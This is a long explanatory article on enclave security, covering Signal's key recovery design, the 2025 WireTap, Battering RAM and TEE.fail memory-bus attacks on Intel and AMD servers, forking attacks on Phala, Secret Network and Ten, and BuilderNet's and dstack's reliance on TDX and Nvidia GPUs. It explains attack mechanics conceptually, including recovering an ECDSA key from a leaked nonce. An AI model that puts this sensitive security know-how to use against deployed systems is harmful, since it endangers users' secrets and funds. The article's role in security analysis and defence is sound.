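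The enclave must therefore keep an accurate count of wrong guesses, which turned out to be hard. If it kept the count on disk, the operator could reset the count by restoring an old copy of the disk, even an encrypted one. So Signal keeps the counts and the secrets in the enclave's memory and never seals them to disk.

Data in memory is lost in a power cut, so several enclaves have to hold the same data. But an operator could then start 1,000 copies, cut them off from one another and make ten guesses at each, for a total of 10,000, enough to try every four-digit PIN. To prevent this, Signal's enclaves use Raft, a protocol in which a majority of the servers must record a change before it takes effect.

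The design drew criticism when Signal introduced PINs in 2020. The cryptographer Matthew Green sympathised with the developers in *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (2020), on his blog Cryptography Engineering, but objected that security for people with short PINs depends entirely on SGX. The software developer Wladimir Palant explained why in *Does Signal's Secure Value Recovery really work* (2020). He argued that if users had to trust Signal's server to limit PIN guesses, "not much would be gained" over uploading the data unencrypted.

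SGAxe showed that they had reason to worry. An attacker who reads c2 from the enclave can guess the PIN without limit. A stolen attestation key is worse, because Signal's enclaves use attestation to verify one another. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the key to pass off a fake server as a member of the group. Raft tolerates crashed servers but not malicious ones, so the fake server could make itself the leader, alter the stored secrets and send false answers to phones.

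The master key depends on c1 as well as c2, and c1 is as hard to guess as the user's passphrase. A user with a long, strong passphrase would therefore be safe even if c2 leaked. Signal built the system to protect users whose passphrases were easier to guess.

### Splitting the secret across three vendors

SVR2, the second version of Signal's key recovery system, moved to Intel's newer attestation scheme and to server SGX. Signal writes in its documentation that server SGX has different memory guarantees and that SVR2 is designed to be as safe as possible under them.

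*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) explains one of the precautions. Server SGX no longer detects when an attacker on the memory bus restores old data, which could erase a server's record of a wrong guess. Signal runs seven servers in each group. Under ordinary Raft, four of them have to record a guess. Two sets of four may share only one server, and if the attacker resets it, a new majority can form with no record of the guess. Signal requires five servers to record it. Any two sets of five share at least three servers, so at least one still has the record even if the attacker resets two.

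SVR2 still depended on Intel alone. The third version, SVR3, uses three groups of enclaves from different vendors: Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's, and Amazon's TEE, Nitro, in Amazon's. In 2019, before SGAxe, Lund had proposed mixing vendors.

Giving each group a copy of the PIN check would have made things worse, because breaking any one of them would reveal the PIN. SVR3 uses the same kind of oblivious function as private set intersection. Each group has its own secret key for each user. The phone disguises the PIN and sends it to all three, and each applies its key without seeing the PIN. In simplified form, the phone then calculates

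K = H(F(k₁, PIN), F(k₂, PIN), F(k₃, PIN))

where F is the oblivious function, k₁ to k₃ are the groups' keys, H is a hash, and K unlocks the user's secret. If any of the three answers is missing, the phone can't calculate K.

The groups never find out whether a PIN was correct. Each one simply deletes its key after a fixed number of uses, u, unless the user's phone renews the allowance. With n groups, of which t + 1 must answer, the number of guesses an attacker can make is

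n × u / (t + 1), rounded down.

Signal uses three groups and requires answers from all three, so t is 2 and the attacker gets u guesses. If two answers were enough, an attacker could spread the requests over different pairs of groups, which would allow 15 guesses instead of 10 when u is 10.

An attacker who breaks into two of the groups is still bound by the third group's limit. Breaking into all three would remove the limit, but the attacker would still have to guess the PIN.

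A thief has to break all three of Signal's groups, whereas on Secret Network the secret from any one node was enough, so each additional node increased the risk. If each group has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million.

The three groups are not entirely independent. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 worked against both Intel and AMD processors. If those two fail together, the chance of losing all three rises to one in 10,000, which is still a hundredth of the risk of relying on one vendor. Signal's engineers also wrote the enclave software for all three groups, so a programming error like those V12 found in contact discovery, or a dishonest insider at Signal, could affect them all. Connell and colleagues considered sharing the work among separate organisations, but say reliable and trustworthy ones are hard and expensive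 to find.

Signal also avoided a weakness of Secret Network, whose enclaves would send their keys to any new software version that the company had signed. SVR3's enclaves share data only with enclaves that have the same measurement. When Signal releases a new version, each user's phone stores the secret again on the new servers, and anyone can inspect the code before that happens. Signal has to run both versions for about 90 days while users update their apps.

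Connell and colleagues put the cost of the servers at a quarter of a US cent per user per year, and recovering a key takes about a third of a second. The greater drawback is reliability, because nobody can recover anything while one of the three groups is down. If a group loses its data permanently, most phones can store the secret again, but someone who has just lost their phone cannot recover it. Signal chose this deliberately, and says in its documentation that it will "happily discard every secret in the system" before it lets one leak.

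In July 2024, SVR2 was in production, millions of people were using an initial version of SVR3, and Signal was still deploying the rest of it. It is unclear whether SVR3 protects every user in late 2026. According to CyberInsider, contact discovery still relies on SGX alone.

WireTap, one of the 2025 attacks, extracted an attestation key from an SGX machine that was "in fully trusted status", according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News' *New WireTap attack extracts Intel SGX* (2025). When a new server joins one of Signal's server groups and proves it has the right measurement, an existing server sends it the whole database. A forged quote could therefore be enough to obtain every secret SVR2 holds, if somebody with control of Signal's systems let the fake server connect and Signal had no other check on the machine. Under SVR3, the same forgery would yield only one of the three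 parts. Signal doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the 2025 attacks.

### What a failure would expose

No one is publicly known to have stolen contacts or PIN-protected data from Signal's enclaves. As with Secret Network, a theft might leave no trace, but far fewer people could attempt one because they would need control of Signal's servers or its cloud providers' machines.

Signal's responses to legal demands are some evidence that it holds little user data. A US grand jury subpoena in October 2026 named four phone numbers, only one of which had an account. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), from the anoni.net community, Signal handed over the time the account was created and the date it last connected. This is consistent with Signal being unable to read users' contacts, but it would also have had nothing more to hand over under the old hashing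 system if it had kept no logs.

If SGX failed completely, contact discovery would be about as private as it was before 2017. Signal, or whoever controlled its servers, could read the address books that phones sent, and users would again have to trust that nobody did. Signal doesn't store the address books, so an attacker would mainly get those sent during the attack.

Key recovery carries more risk than contact discovery. Without it, the contacts and account data that a PIN protects would have stayed on people's phones. The enclaves hold a secret for every user with a PIN, so breaking them could expose every user with a short PIN at once, including people who haven't opened the app for months. Signal has done more for key recovery than for contact discovery to avoid depending on a single chip maker, and it was right to start with key recovery.

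The messages would remain encrypted in either case. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had produced computer-checked proofs of encryption properties of the code Signal uses for one-to-one chats. The proofs do not cover the servers, so they do not affect the case for the enclaves.

Signal now also offers optional backups, which save an encrypted copy of a user's messages every day. A PIN would be a weak defence for a whole message history, and these backups use a 64-character recovery key that Signal says is never shared with its service. In June 2026, the FBI warned that Russian intelligence hackers were tricking users into handing over their recovery keys, which let the hackers get the full message history without attacking any server (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says Russian spies now trick Signal users*).

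## Blockchains on server SGX: Phala, Secret and Crust in 2025

An attacker needs control of Signal's servers to reach its enclaves, but on a permissionless network the attacker can buy a server and apply to join. Attestation is the only barrier, so a server owner who can forge a quote can join.

Several blockchains accepted this risk so that anyone could take part. Secret Network and Phala both ran private smart contracts in SGX, and Secret still kept one master key in every node. Crust, a storage network, used SGX to check that the people it paid to store files were storing them.

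*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a TEE-based blockchain, explains why these networks are hard to protect. Adding operators strengthens integrity, because if many run the same computation, a single honest one can notice that the results differ. But it weakens confidentiality, as it did with Secret Network's shared seed. Operators can split the secret and compute on the pieces, but this slows the network. The engineer recalls answering "No, but I believe we can get there" when asked whether a decentralised TEE network could be trusted with a billion dollars.

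The networks knew that SGX had a poor security record. According to Chuang and colleagues, the networks often argued that attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. This fairly described earlier work on physical attacks. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues worked out an enclave's access patterns by recording the memory addresses that a processor sends out unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of recording memory traffic at around $170,000.

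### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a key

In *WireTap*, Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025) extracted an attestation key from an SGX server in fully trusted status, using an interposer that copies memory traffic without changing it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, anyone can build the device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, and the researchers had the key within 45 minutes.

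The researchers slowed the memory traffic so that cheap equipment could record it. They also emptied the processor's cache, which forced the enclave to fetch its data from memory, where the interposer could intercept it. A server's owner can do both because the owner controls the operating system.

The researchers could not decrypt what they recorded. But because server SGX's encryption is deterministic, they could build a dictionary of ciphertexts with known contents and look up later ciphertexts in it. This works only for data with few possible values, and the program that signs quotes handles such data every time it signs.

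Intel's newer attestation scheme signs quotes with ECDSA, a standard signature method. The signer has a permanent private key d, here the attestation key, and picks a new secret number k for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates r from k, and then

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

where h is a hash of the quote, n is a fixed public number, and "mod n" means that only remainders after division by n count. Anyone who has the quote knows h, r and s, but not d or k. Someone who also learns k can rearrange the formula and calculate the private key:

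d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

Suppose n is 23, the private key d is 7, and for one signature k is 5, r is 4 and h is 3. Then h + r × d is 31, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by n. To divide 8 by k, we find the number that leaves a remainder of 8 when multiplied by 5. This is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100 = 4 × 23 + 8, so s is 20. An attacker who knows k calculates s × k − h = 20 × 5 − 3 = 97, which leaves a remainder of 5. The private key must leave the same remainder when multiplied by r, and 7 does, because 4 × 7 = 28 = 23 + 5. In real signatures n has 78 digits, but the calculation is the same and takes a computer almost no time.

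The attacker therefore needs k. To calculate r, the signing program multiplies a fixed public point on a curve by k. To save time, it splits k into groups of a few bits and fetches a precomputed result from a table for each group. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries and the program makes 64 fetches for a 256-bit k. Anyone can calculate the entries, but the order in which the program fetches them reveals k. In their poster on TEE.fail, which extended WireTap to newer servers, Chuang and colleagues show how to read that order by collecting the ciphertexts of the table entries in a dictionary and matching each fetched value against it. Each match gives them a few more bits of k.

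The usual defence against side channels, reading the whole table on every fetch, does not help here. It keeps the pattern of addresses the same, but the program still has to put the entry it wants somewhere in memory, and the ciphertext there reveals the entry. An attacker could therefore get the key even if the developer had followed all the standard advice.

The researchers suggested several defences, according to SecurityWeek. One is to encrypt the signature inside the quote, because an attacker who has k but can't see r and s can't calculate d. Another is to mix enough random data into each encrypted block that repeated values encrypt differently. A third is to run the memory faster, which makes it harder to record, though four weeks later TEE.fail recorded the faster memory of newer servers.

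Developers can add random data to their own programs, but only new processors could fix the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for their machines, describes waiting for new processors as unrealistic.

### Battering RAM

A second team, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, published a physical attack on server SGX at the same time, called Battering RAM. Its interposer, which cost less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, alters the memory traffic instead of only recording it.

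The device waits until Intel's start-up check is over, then makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. The same Leuven team had taken part in an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but the hardware remained vulnerable to the new device.

Redirected addresses are dangerous because SGX separates enclaves by address. Johnson and colleagues explain that it encrypts all enclaves with the same key and relies on access checks inside the processor to keep them apart. An attacker could, in principle, copy the ciphertext of a victim's enclave through the second address, wait until the attacker's own enclave occupies the original address, and put the old ciphertext back. The processor would then decrypt the victim's data for the attacker. Intel confirms that Battering RAM gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and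 that attackers can use either method to get at attestation keys.

| Attack | What the device does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | Records unencrypted addresses | About $170,000, as later work cites it |
| WireTap (2025) | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Redirects addresses to read and change data | Under €50 |

Battering RAM is cheaper than WireTap and gives the attacker more power, but the optional integrity mode on Intel's recent servers helps against it. An integrity check can't detect WireTap, because WireTap doesn't change anything in memory.

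### What the researchers did to four networks

Seto and colleagues used the stolen key to write their own quoting enclave, which signed whatever they gave it. They used it against Secret Network, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers registered a fake enclave on Secret Network's test network and received the consensus seed. Their machine had every fix Intel offered, whereas the researchers who extracted the live network's seed in 2022 needed an unpatched one. Secret Network says the 2025 researchers explicitly assured it that they had taken nothing from the live network.

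The researchers obtained the keys that encrypt Phala's contract data in much the same way. SecurityWeek reports that each network's keys let them decrypt the contents of smart contracts throughout that network.

Crust had a different problem because it used enclaves mainly to prove that each node held the files it was supposed to hold. The researchers modified the enclave, signed its quote with the stolen key, and produced false proofs of storage. An operator could do the same to get paid for files it doesn't store. The attack leaks no secrets, but it makes the network's record of which nodes hold which files unreliable.

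Less is public about IntegriTEE, which offers confidential computing to other blockchains. Secret Network lists it among the networks the researchers attacked and says they extracted sensitive data, but does not describe how.

All of these attacks began with a forged quote, but Chuang and colleagues also obtained Secret Network's master key without forging one. They left the attestation key alone and used their interposer to extract one node's private key from Secret Network's own enclave. Secret Network encrypts the master key for each node that joins, so that private key was enough to decrypt it. Protecting the attestation key better or refusing to let strangers join may therefore not be enough to secure a network.

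Even if Intel hardened its quoting enclave perfectly, every operator who already runs a node could still extract the master key. Each program that handles a secret needs its own defences against repeated ciphertexts, and Secret Network's enclave is an ordinary application written by a small company whose network was worth about $57 million.

### Intel and AMD call it out of scope

Intel left WireTap and Battering RAM outside its threat model and kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD also treats these attacks as out of scope and plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

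For a network that relies on Intel to decide which machines to trust, this reply is worse than the slow response of 2022, when Intel did eventually stop trusting machines that lacked the fix and SCRT Labs could filter them out sooner with Intel's help. In 2025 there was no fix, so there was no TCB recovery and no group of unpatched machines to exclude. A server with an interposer keeps its trusted status, and so does one whose attestation key somebody has extracted, unless Intel learns of the theft and revokes its certificate.

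Intel advises anyone relying on a machine to understand how well it is physically protected, and adds that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. This is sensible for a bank that rents servers from a company it knows. But on a permissionless network, a new node sends its quote to software run by strangers who cannot visit the building where the node is kept. Schneier's objection that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access is strongest here, because these networks had no other protection.

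### Three networks respond

Phala (2025) announced on 30 September that it was shutting down its SGX machines and moving to Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. It said the attack had not affected its network because the master key was held by "gatekeepers", a restricted group of nodes that had admitted no new members since the network began.

The claim about the master key is plausible, because becoming a gatekeeper took permission as well as attestation, so an outsider could not do it with a forged quote alone. But Phala's contracts run on separate machines called workers, and a worker needs the keys to the contract it runs. Phala wrote that arbitrary SGX nodes could not join its network, yet the same announcement said that it would no longer admit new SGX workers. If the researchers could read contract data, as SecurityWeek reports, then keeping the master key safe did not keep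 that data private.

Phala also described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". It was right that WireTap had not been shown to work on TDX, but TDX uses deterministic encryption too. Twenty-eight days later, the same researchers published TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from TDX servers.

Crust played down the attack, calling it "extremely high-threshold" because it requires physical access and control of particular server hardware, according to DePIN Hub's summary of its reply in *Crust and Phala-Network Security Clarifications* (2025). Crust said that the blockchain's consensus and the storage of several copies kept its users' files and coins secure.

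An attack that costs less than $1,000 and takes 45 minutes does not have a very high threshold when the attacker owns the server. The point about copies is also weaker than it sounds. If a network wants ten copies of a file and one operator runs six fake nodes that claim to hold it, the network counts ten copies when only four exist. If those four disappear, the file is gone, but the record still shows six copies. Crust is probably right about the coins, since the researchers did not attack its ledger.

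Secret Network made the most thorough changes. The researchers had warned the affected projects earlier in the year, and Secret Network released version 1.22 of its software before WireTap became public. The upgrade stopped new nodes from joining and limited the network to a list of known operators. It also replaced the seed, in case somebody else had found the same attack. The company says it knows of no other project that took such precautions.

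Closing registration was the right decision because it stops the attack that the researchers carried out on the test network, even if Intel never repairs anything. The list protects less well against the operators on it. Each still has a machine that holds the seed, and Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with such a machine and an interposer can extract the seed. The list makes any given node less likely to belong to a thief, but a single thief could still compromise the whole network. The new seed, like the one before it, protects only data encrypted after it took effect.

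After TEE.fail, Secret Network told users and node operators that they did not need to do anything. It described physical access as "effectively impossible" in a data centre, where certified cloud companies control who enters. That argument applies to the servers the company runs for its separate AI and virtual-machine products, but to the blockchain's nodes only if their operators also keep them in such data centres.

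The company planned to reopen registration in version 1.23, subject to a vote of the network's governance except for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It also joined Phala and others in a scheme for checking that servers are in known data centres. It was looking for ways to harden Intel's quoting enclave, work it called complex and high-risk. This would make quotes harder to forge but would not protect the key in Secret Network's own enclave.

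### Whether permissionless networks can still use enclaves

All of these responses except Crust's restrict who may take part. Seto and colleagues recommended this, advising networks not to let "arbitrary entities" join as trusted nodes. Secret Network says it still values permissionless participation and wants to balance it against security.

Developers argued about the consequences in *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a discussion on the forum of Polkadot, the blockchain platform that Phala connects to. One participant wrote that WireTap did not really change anything, because physical access had always been a known weakness of SGX. The participant argued that projects should limit who can touch the machines or avoid depending on any single one, and that SGX would then still make them more secure. Another replied that this was why the attack "blows up the possibility of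 permissionless participation". The attack matters less if the operators are known and trusted, but users must then trust the operators again, which the enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

Both have a point, and they disagree less than it seems. The weakness was old, but the fall in the cost of exploiting it, from $170,000 to under $1,000, changes who can do so. At the old price, a network's developers might have reasoned that nobody would attack it for the sake of some private payments, but now a curious hobbyist might. Enclaves remain useful when the operators are known, because they protect against software attacks and careless staff, and an operator who wants to cheat has to open a machine and attach a device to it. But they no longer protect a secret well enough to justify sending it to a complete stranger.

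Permissionless networks can protect integrity without relying on any one enclave by having several nodes run the same program and compare the results, as Secret Network does for its ledger. Phala gave each contract to one worker, so no other worker could check its results. This saves a great deal of computing, but it makes the correctness of each result depend on one enclave.

### Forking attacks

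An enclave's operator can mislead its users without breaking the chip, because the operator decides when the enclave runs, how many copies of it run and which messages reach it. In a forking attack, the operator creates two versions of the same history, for example by running a second copy of the enclave and hiding recent events from that copy. Signal guarded against the same danger by stopping operators from starting a thousand copies of its PIN database.

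Annika Wilde and three colleagues found such attacks on Phala, Secret Network and Ten, a network built on top of Ethereum. According to *When Trust Becomes a Vulnerability*, from HGI, the IT security institute at Ruhr University Bochum, they successfully simulated the attacks on all three systems. Their web page *Case Studies* explains how each attack works.

The attack on Phala works because a single worker runs each contract. For example, a contract might record whether a borrower has repaid a loan. The worker's operator copies the enclave while the answer is still "no" and cuts the copy off from the blockchain. The borrower then repays, and the original enclave changes its answer to "yes". When somebody asks about the loan, the operator passes the question to the copy, which decrypts it and answers "no". The answer is out of date, but it comes from a genuine enclave running the right code.

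Phala's workers send regular heartbeats to show that they are still running. Only the gatekeepers check these heartbeats, so an enclave doesn't detect when it is isolated from the others. The researchers proposed that enclaves exchange heartbeats and include in every answer the number of the latest block they have received. Phala added the block number to its signed answers in May 2025, ten months after the researchers reported the problem. Users still have to compare that number with the current state of the blockchain.

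The attack on Secret Network does not even require the attacker to run a node. When a user queries a contract, the app encrypts the query and a hash of the contract's code, but sends the contract's address unencrypted. An attacker who can intercept the request first sets up a second contract with the same code, then replaces the address in the request with the second contract's address. Because the code matches the hash, the enclave accepts the request and returns an answer from the second contract's records. If the real contract has counted 101 votes and the copy has counted 100, the user receives the answer 100.

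The app could fix this by binding the address to the encrypted question, so that an enclave can tell if the address has been changed. An operator could still attack by showing an enclave an old version of its own data. These attacks affect the answers a single node gives to users but do not rewrite the ledger, so Secret Network's assurance that coins are safe still holds. However, someone who pays because of a false answer can lose money even if the ledger is correct.

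Ten used its enclaves to hold a lottery. Each enclave draws a random number, and the one with the lowest number gets to propose the next batch of transactions. An operator can start an enclave, let it store its keys on disk, and then start more copies that load the same keys on the same machine. Each copy draws its own number, and the operator submits only the lowest.

If ten operators run one enclave each, everyone has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them runs m copies while the other nine play fairly, that operator's chance is

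m / (m + 9)

Eleven copies give an operator a 55% chance of winning, and 91 copies give 91%. Each copy's draw is genuine, and attestation would confirm that. Ten was already protected against operators who present old data, because Ethereum rejects batches based on an outdated block, but it had not limited how many draws one operator could enter. The researchers suggested giving each running enclave a temporary identity and having the Ethereum contract that accepts the batches track those identities.

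New processors would not have prevented these problems. Even if Phala moved every contract from SGX to TDX, an operator could still copy a virtual machine's enclave software and feed it outdated data unless the responses included a block number. The researchers reported all three problems on 10 July 2024. Ten acknowledged its problem within three weeks and Secret Network did so in April 2025, but HGI reported that both were still working on a solution after the third project had fixed its own.

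## Confidential virtual machines and Nvidia GPUs: BuilderNet and dstack

In September 2025, Phala moved from SGX to Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. TDX and its AMD counterpart, SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A cloud company usually runs many virtual machines on one server and controls them with a hypervisor. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing large numbers of confidential virtual machines, explains that the processor encrypts all of each machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.

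Confidential virtual machines are much easier to use than SGX enclaves. SGX developers had to decide which parts of a program needed protection and adapt them to run without an operating system. With TDX, the clinic that rents a server to analyse patient records could move its existing software there, including the operating system, with almost no changes.

The drawback is that the clinic now depends on the operating system too, and ordinary operating systems weren't designed to run on a machine controlled by an attacker. At start-up, the firmware gives the operating system tables that describe the hardware and can contain small programs for the operating system to run. In an attack called BadAML, the host supplies tables whose programs read and change the virtual machine's private memory. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the virtual machine's own operating system runs the programs.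 *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced BadAML on a server with SEV-SNP. TDX can include the tables in its measurements, but only if the cloud company has configured it correctly.

Measuring a whole virtual machine is also more complicated than measuring an enclave, because an operating system loads most of its parts after it starts. TDX takes one measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents and provides four registers for what loads later. When the start-up software loads a component, it updates a register:

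new value = H(old value, hash of the component)

H is a hash function, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. If the clinic expects the value for components A, B and C but the operator replaces B with X, the register ends up with a different value, and loading more components cannot restore the expected one.

### Why the GPU depends on the processor

Before Nvidia's H100, a confidential virtual machine that needed a GPU had to send its data to an unprotected one. The H100 and later models have a confidential mode, in which the GPU isolates its memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor. Data travels encrypted between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU can also produce a signed report on its state, which Nvidia's attestation service compares with reference measurements.

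The GPU's report covers only part of the computation. The virtual machine receives a user's data first, decrypts them, checks the GPU and then sends it the data. An operator who can read the virtual machine's memory can copy the data there, however well the GPU protects them afterwards. Nvidia therefore requires a processor with its own confidential computing feature, and *C8s* calls that processor the trust anchor for the pair.

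Customers can switch on the GPU's protection without changing their applications, but outsiders have trouble examining it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, list proprietary components, undocumented functions and complex interactions between processor and GPU among the obstacles. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), some of the same researchers had already complained about the lack of transparency.

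### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker with physical access could break the trust anchor without touching the GPU. Their attack, TEE.fail, worked on current servers with DDR5 memory, whereas WireTap had worked on servers with the older DDR4. They built the interposer for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. Intel (2025) lists the affected platforms as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 processors.

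TDX requires at least eight memory modules, which have 16 channels in total. The researchers could record only one channel, but the server's owner controls the operating system and can place the data of interest in the memory that the equipment records. The rest of the attack exploited deterministic encryption in the same way as WireTap, and the researchers needed to observe only one signature.

TEE.fail extracted a more powerful key than WireTap had. WireTap's attestation key signs quotes, while TEE.fail obtained the machine's provisioning certification key, which an Intel enclave uses to certify attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. The researchers could therefore create and certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes for either technology without using Intel's quoting enclave. Hardening the quoting enclave, as Secret Network hoped to do, would not have stopped them.

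The server the researchers attacked was fully updated. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification as "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. A service that also compared the measurements with those of its own program would have rejected that quote, but the researchers could just as easily have signed a quote with the correct measurements.

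On a test network, they also got a forged quote past Automata, a company whose smart contracts check quotes on 11 blockchains. Many other projects build on Automata's contracts. Some add their own restrictions on who may join, but any project that relies only on Automata's check would accept the same forgery.

Accounts differ on how long the attack takes. Schneier calls it a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15 minutes. Neither explains what its figure includes, and the researchers' poster gives no time. The difference matters little if the attacker owns the server and need not hurry, but it matters more for a dishonest data-centre employee, who would have to finish before a colleague walked in and would also need control of the server's operating system.

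The researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025, and services with a list from after 9 November should reject the bot's quotes. The checking tool that came with the bot kept accepting them because it used an old copy of the list. Revocation worked, but Intel knew about the stolen key only because the researchers had advertised it. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

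### AMD's ciphertext hiding

AMD had already tried to stop attackers from learning secrets from repeated ciphertexts, but had concentrated on software attacks. On its earlier processors, a hostile hypervisor could read a virtual machine's encrypted memory and watch for repeated values without any special equipment. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding that can stop the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext.

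Ciphertext hiding has no effect on the memory bus, where an interposer reads the ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine with the feature switched on. OpenSSL's developers had written the signing code so that its timing would not depend on the key, but that did not stop the attack either.

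The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one. The researchers took keys from a program inside the virtual machine, which would let an attacker impersonate that program. They did not extract the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, which belongs to a separate security processor inside the chip.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how to extract a secret seed from Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors, using only software. The chip derives its attestation keys from this seed. The researchers exploited a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on it and read the seed. Like Intel, AMD uses a different key for each firmware version, but anyone with the seed can calculate the key for any version, including one that fixes the flaw.

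AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation for TEE.fail, so developers have to defend their own programs, which The Hacker News warns is likely to take a lot of resources. One proposal, which a reader quotes in the comments on Schneier's post, puts a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data so that the encrypted blocks do not repeat. This would double the memory needed for the data.

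### BuilderNet and the value of seeing an order first

Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. The participant whose turn it is to propose the block usually gets it from a specialist called a builder. The builder collects pending transactions and chooses their order, and that choice can be worth a lot of money.

Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 tokens, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Ignoring fees, a user who pays 100 ether should receive 90,909 tokens. A dishonest builder who sees the order in advance can buy tokens just before the user does and sell them just after.

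| Trade | Ether in the exchange afterwards | Tokens in the exchange afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Builder buys 90,909 tokens for 100 ether | 1,100 | 909,091 |
| User buys 75,758 tokens for 100 ether | 1,200 | 833,333 |
| Builder sells 90,909 tokens for 118 ether | 1,082 | 924,242 |

The user gets a sixth fewer tokens than expected, and the builder makes 18 ether. Users can set the worst price they will accept, but a builder who can read the order can see that limit and trade right up to it. Professional traders, who send bundles of transactions that have to run together, also worry that a dishonest builder could take a bundle apart and keep the profitable step.

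Flashbots, a research and development organisation, is developing BuilderNet, in which several operators run block-building software in TDX virtual machines. TDX should prevent the operators from reading the orders or changing the software. BuilderNet processes millions of dollars in value each month, according to Chuang and colleagues.

The researchers used TEE.fail against a BuilderNet instance in a laboratory and showed that a malicious operator could extract the configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. The public ledger would record the operator's trades, but not how the operator had learned of the orders.

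Stolen orders lose their value quickly because an order on BuilderNet has to stay secret only until its block is public, whereas Secret Network's users needed their payments to stay private for years. To go on making money, a thief would have to keep a dishonest node in the network. Removing that node would end the losses, but somebody would first have to identify it.

### Testing Flashbots' reply

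Flashbots replied that the 2025 attacks "are not applicable to BuilderNet" and do not let anyone trade ahead of its users. It pointed out that the researchers had attacked a laboratory instance. In production, operators must run their nodes in approved clouds, where they cannot touch the hardware. BuilderNet also checks each node's attestation and compares its internet address against a list. Flashbots concluded that it did not need to change anything.

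The laboratory argument is weak, because responsible researchers don't steal from live financial systems to demonstrate an attack, and a test instance is enough to show what a dishonest operator could do. The argument about approved clouds is much stronger. BuilderNet's operators rent their servers, so a dishonest one cannot open the machine and attach an interposer. An outsider who forges a quote at home will not have an address on the approved list. Flashbots is probably right that the attack would fail against the current network.

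However, this defence means users must trust more people than the technology was supposed to require. Chuang and colleagues observe that many applications use TEEs explicitly to avoid having to trust the operator. BuilderNet's users may not have to trust the operator who rents the server, but they do have to trust the cloud company that owns it and whoever approves the operators and clouds.

Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* shows this dependence. T-Time is a software attack that can recover data from a TDX virtual machine when the running time of the machine's code depends on secrets. The attacker needs full control of the host and a modified hypervisor. Flashbots decided that its products were not directly affected because it trusts its cloud providers not to act maliciously at the hypervisor level. Intel designed TDX so that customers would not have to trust the hypervisor. Flashbots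 also said it would audit its code for the weakness, which would give users some protection if a provider did act maliciously.

Trusting the cloud providers is reasonable for now, since a large one would be foolish to risk its reputation for a share of BuilderNet's trades. A single employee might be more tempted, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author used to work at Flashbots, argues that it would be hard to install an interposer in a guarded data centre without leaving traces or witnesses.

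Flashbots also wants to open BuilderNet to anyone, and the approved list could not then protect it in the same way. Flashbots is helping to design a check that a machine is in an approved data centre, and in the longer term it hopes to rely more on cryptography. BuilderNet was still restricted to approved operators when the 2026 post appeared, and that restriction, more than TDX, would have kept a TEE.fail attacker out.

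### dstack and a GPU in another computer

dstack is an open-source toolkit, associated with Phala, that lets developers run existing programs in TDX virtual machines with few changes. Chuang and colleagues used forged quotes to break TDX's guarantees for all applications that rely on it.

They then attacked two applications that used Nvidia GPUs. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which are interactive documents for writing and running code, and the other is a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection.

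The GPU evidence was genuine but came from a different computer. It showed that a real Nvidia GPU was in confidential mode, but not that the GPU was connected to the virtual machine whose quote accompanied the evidence.

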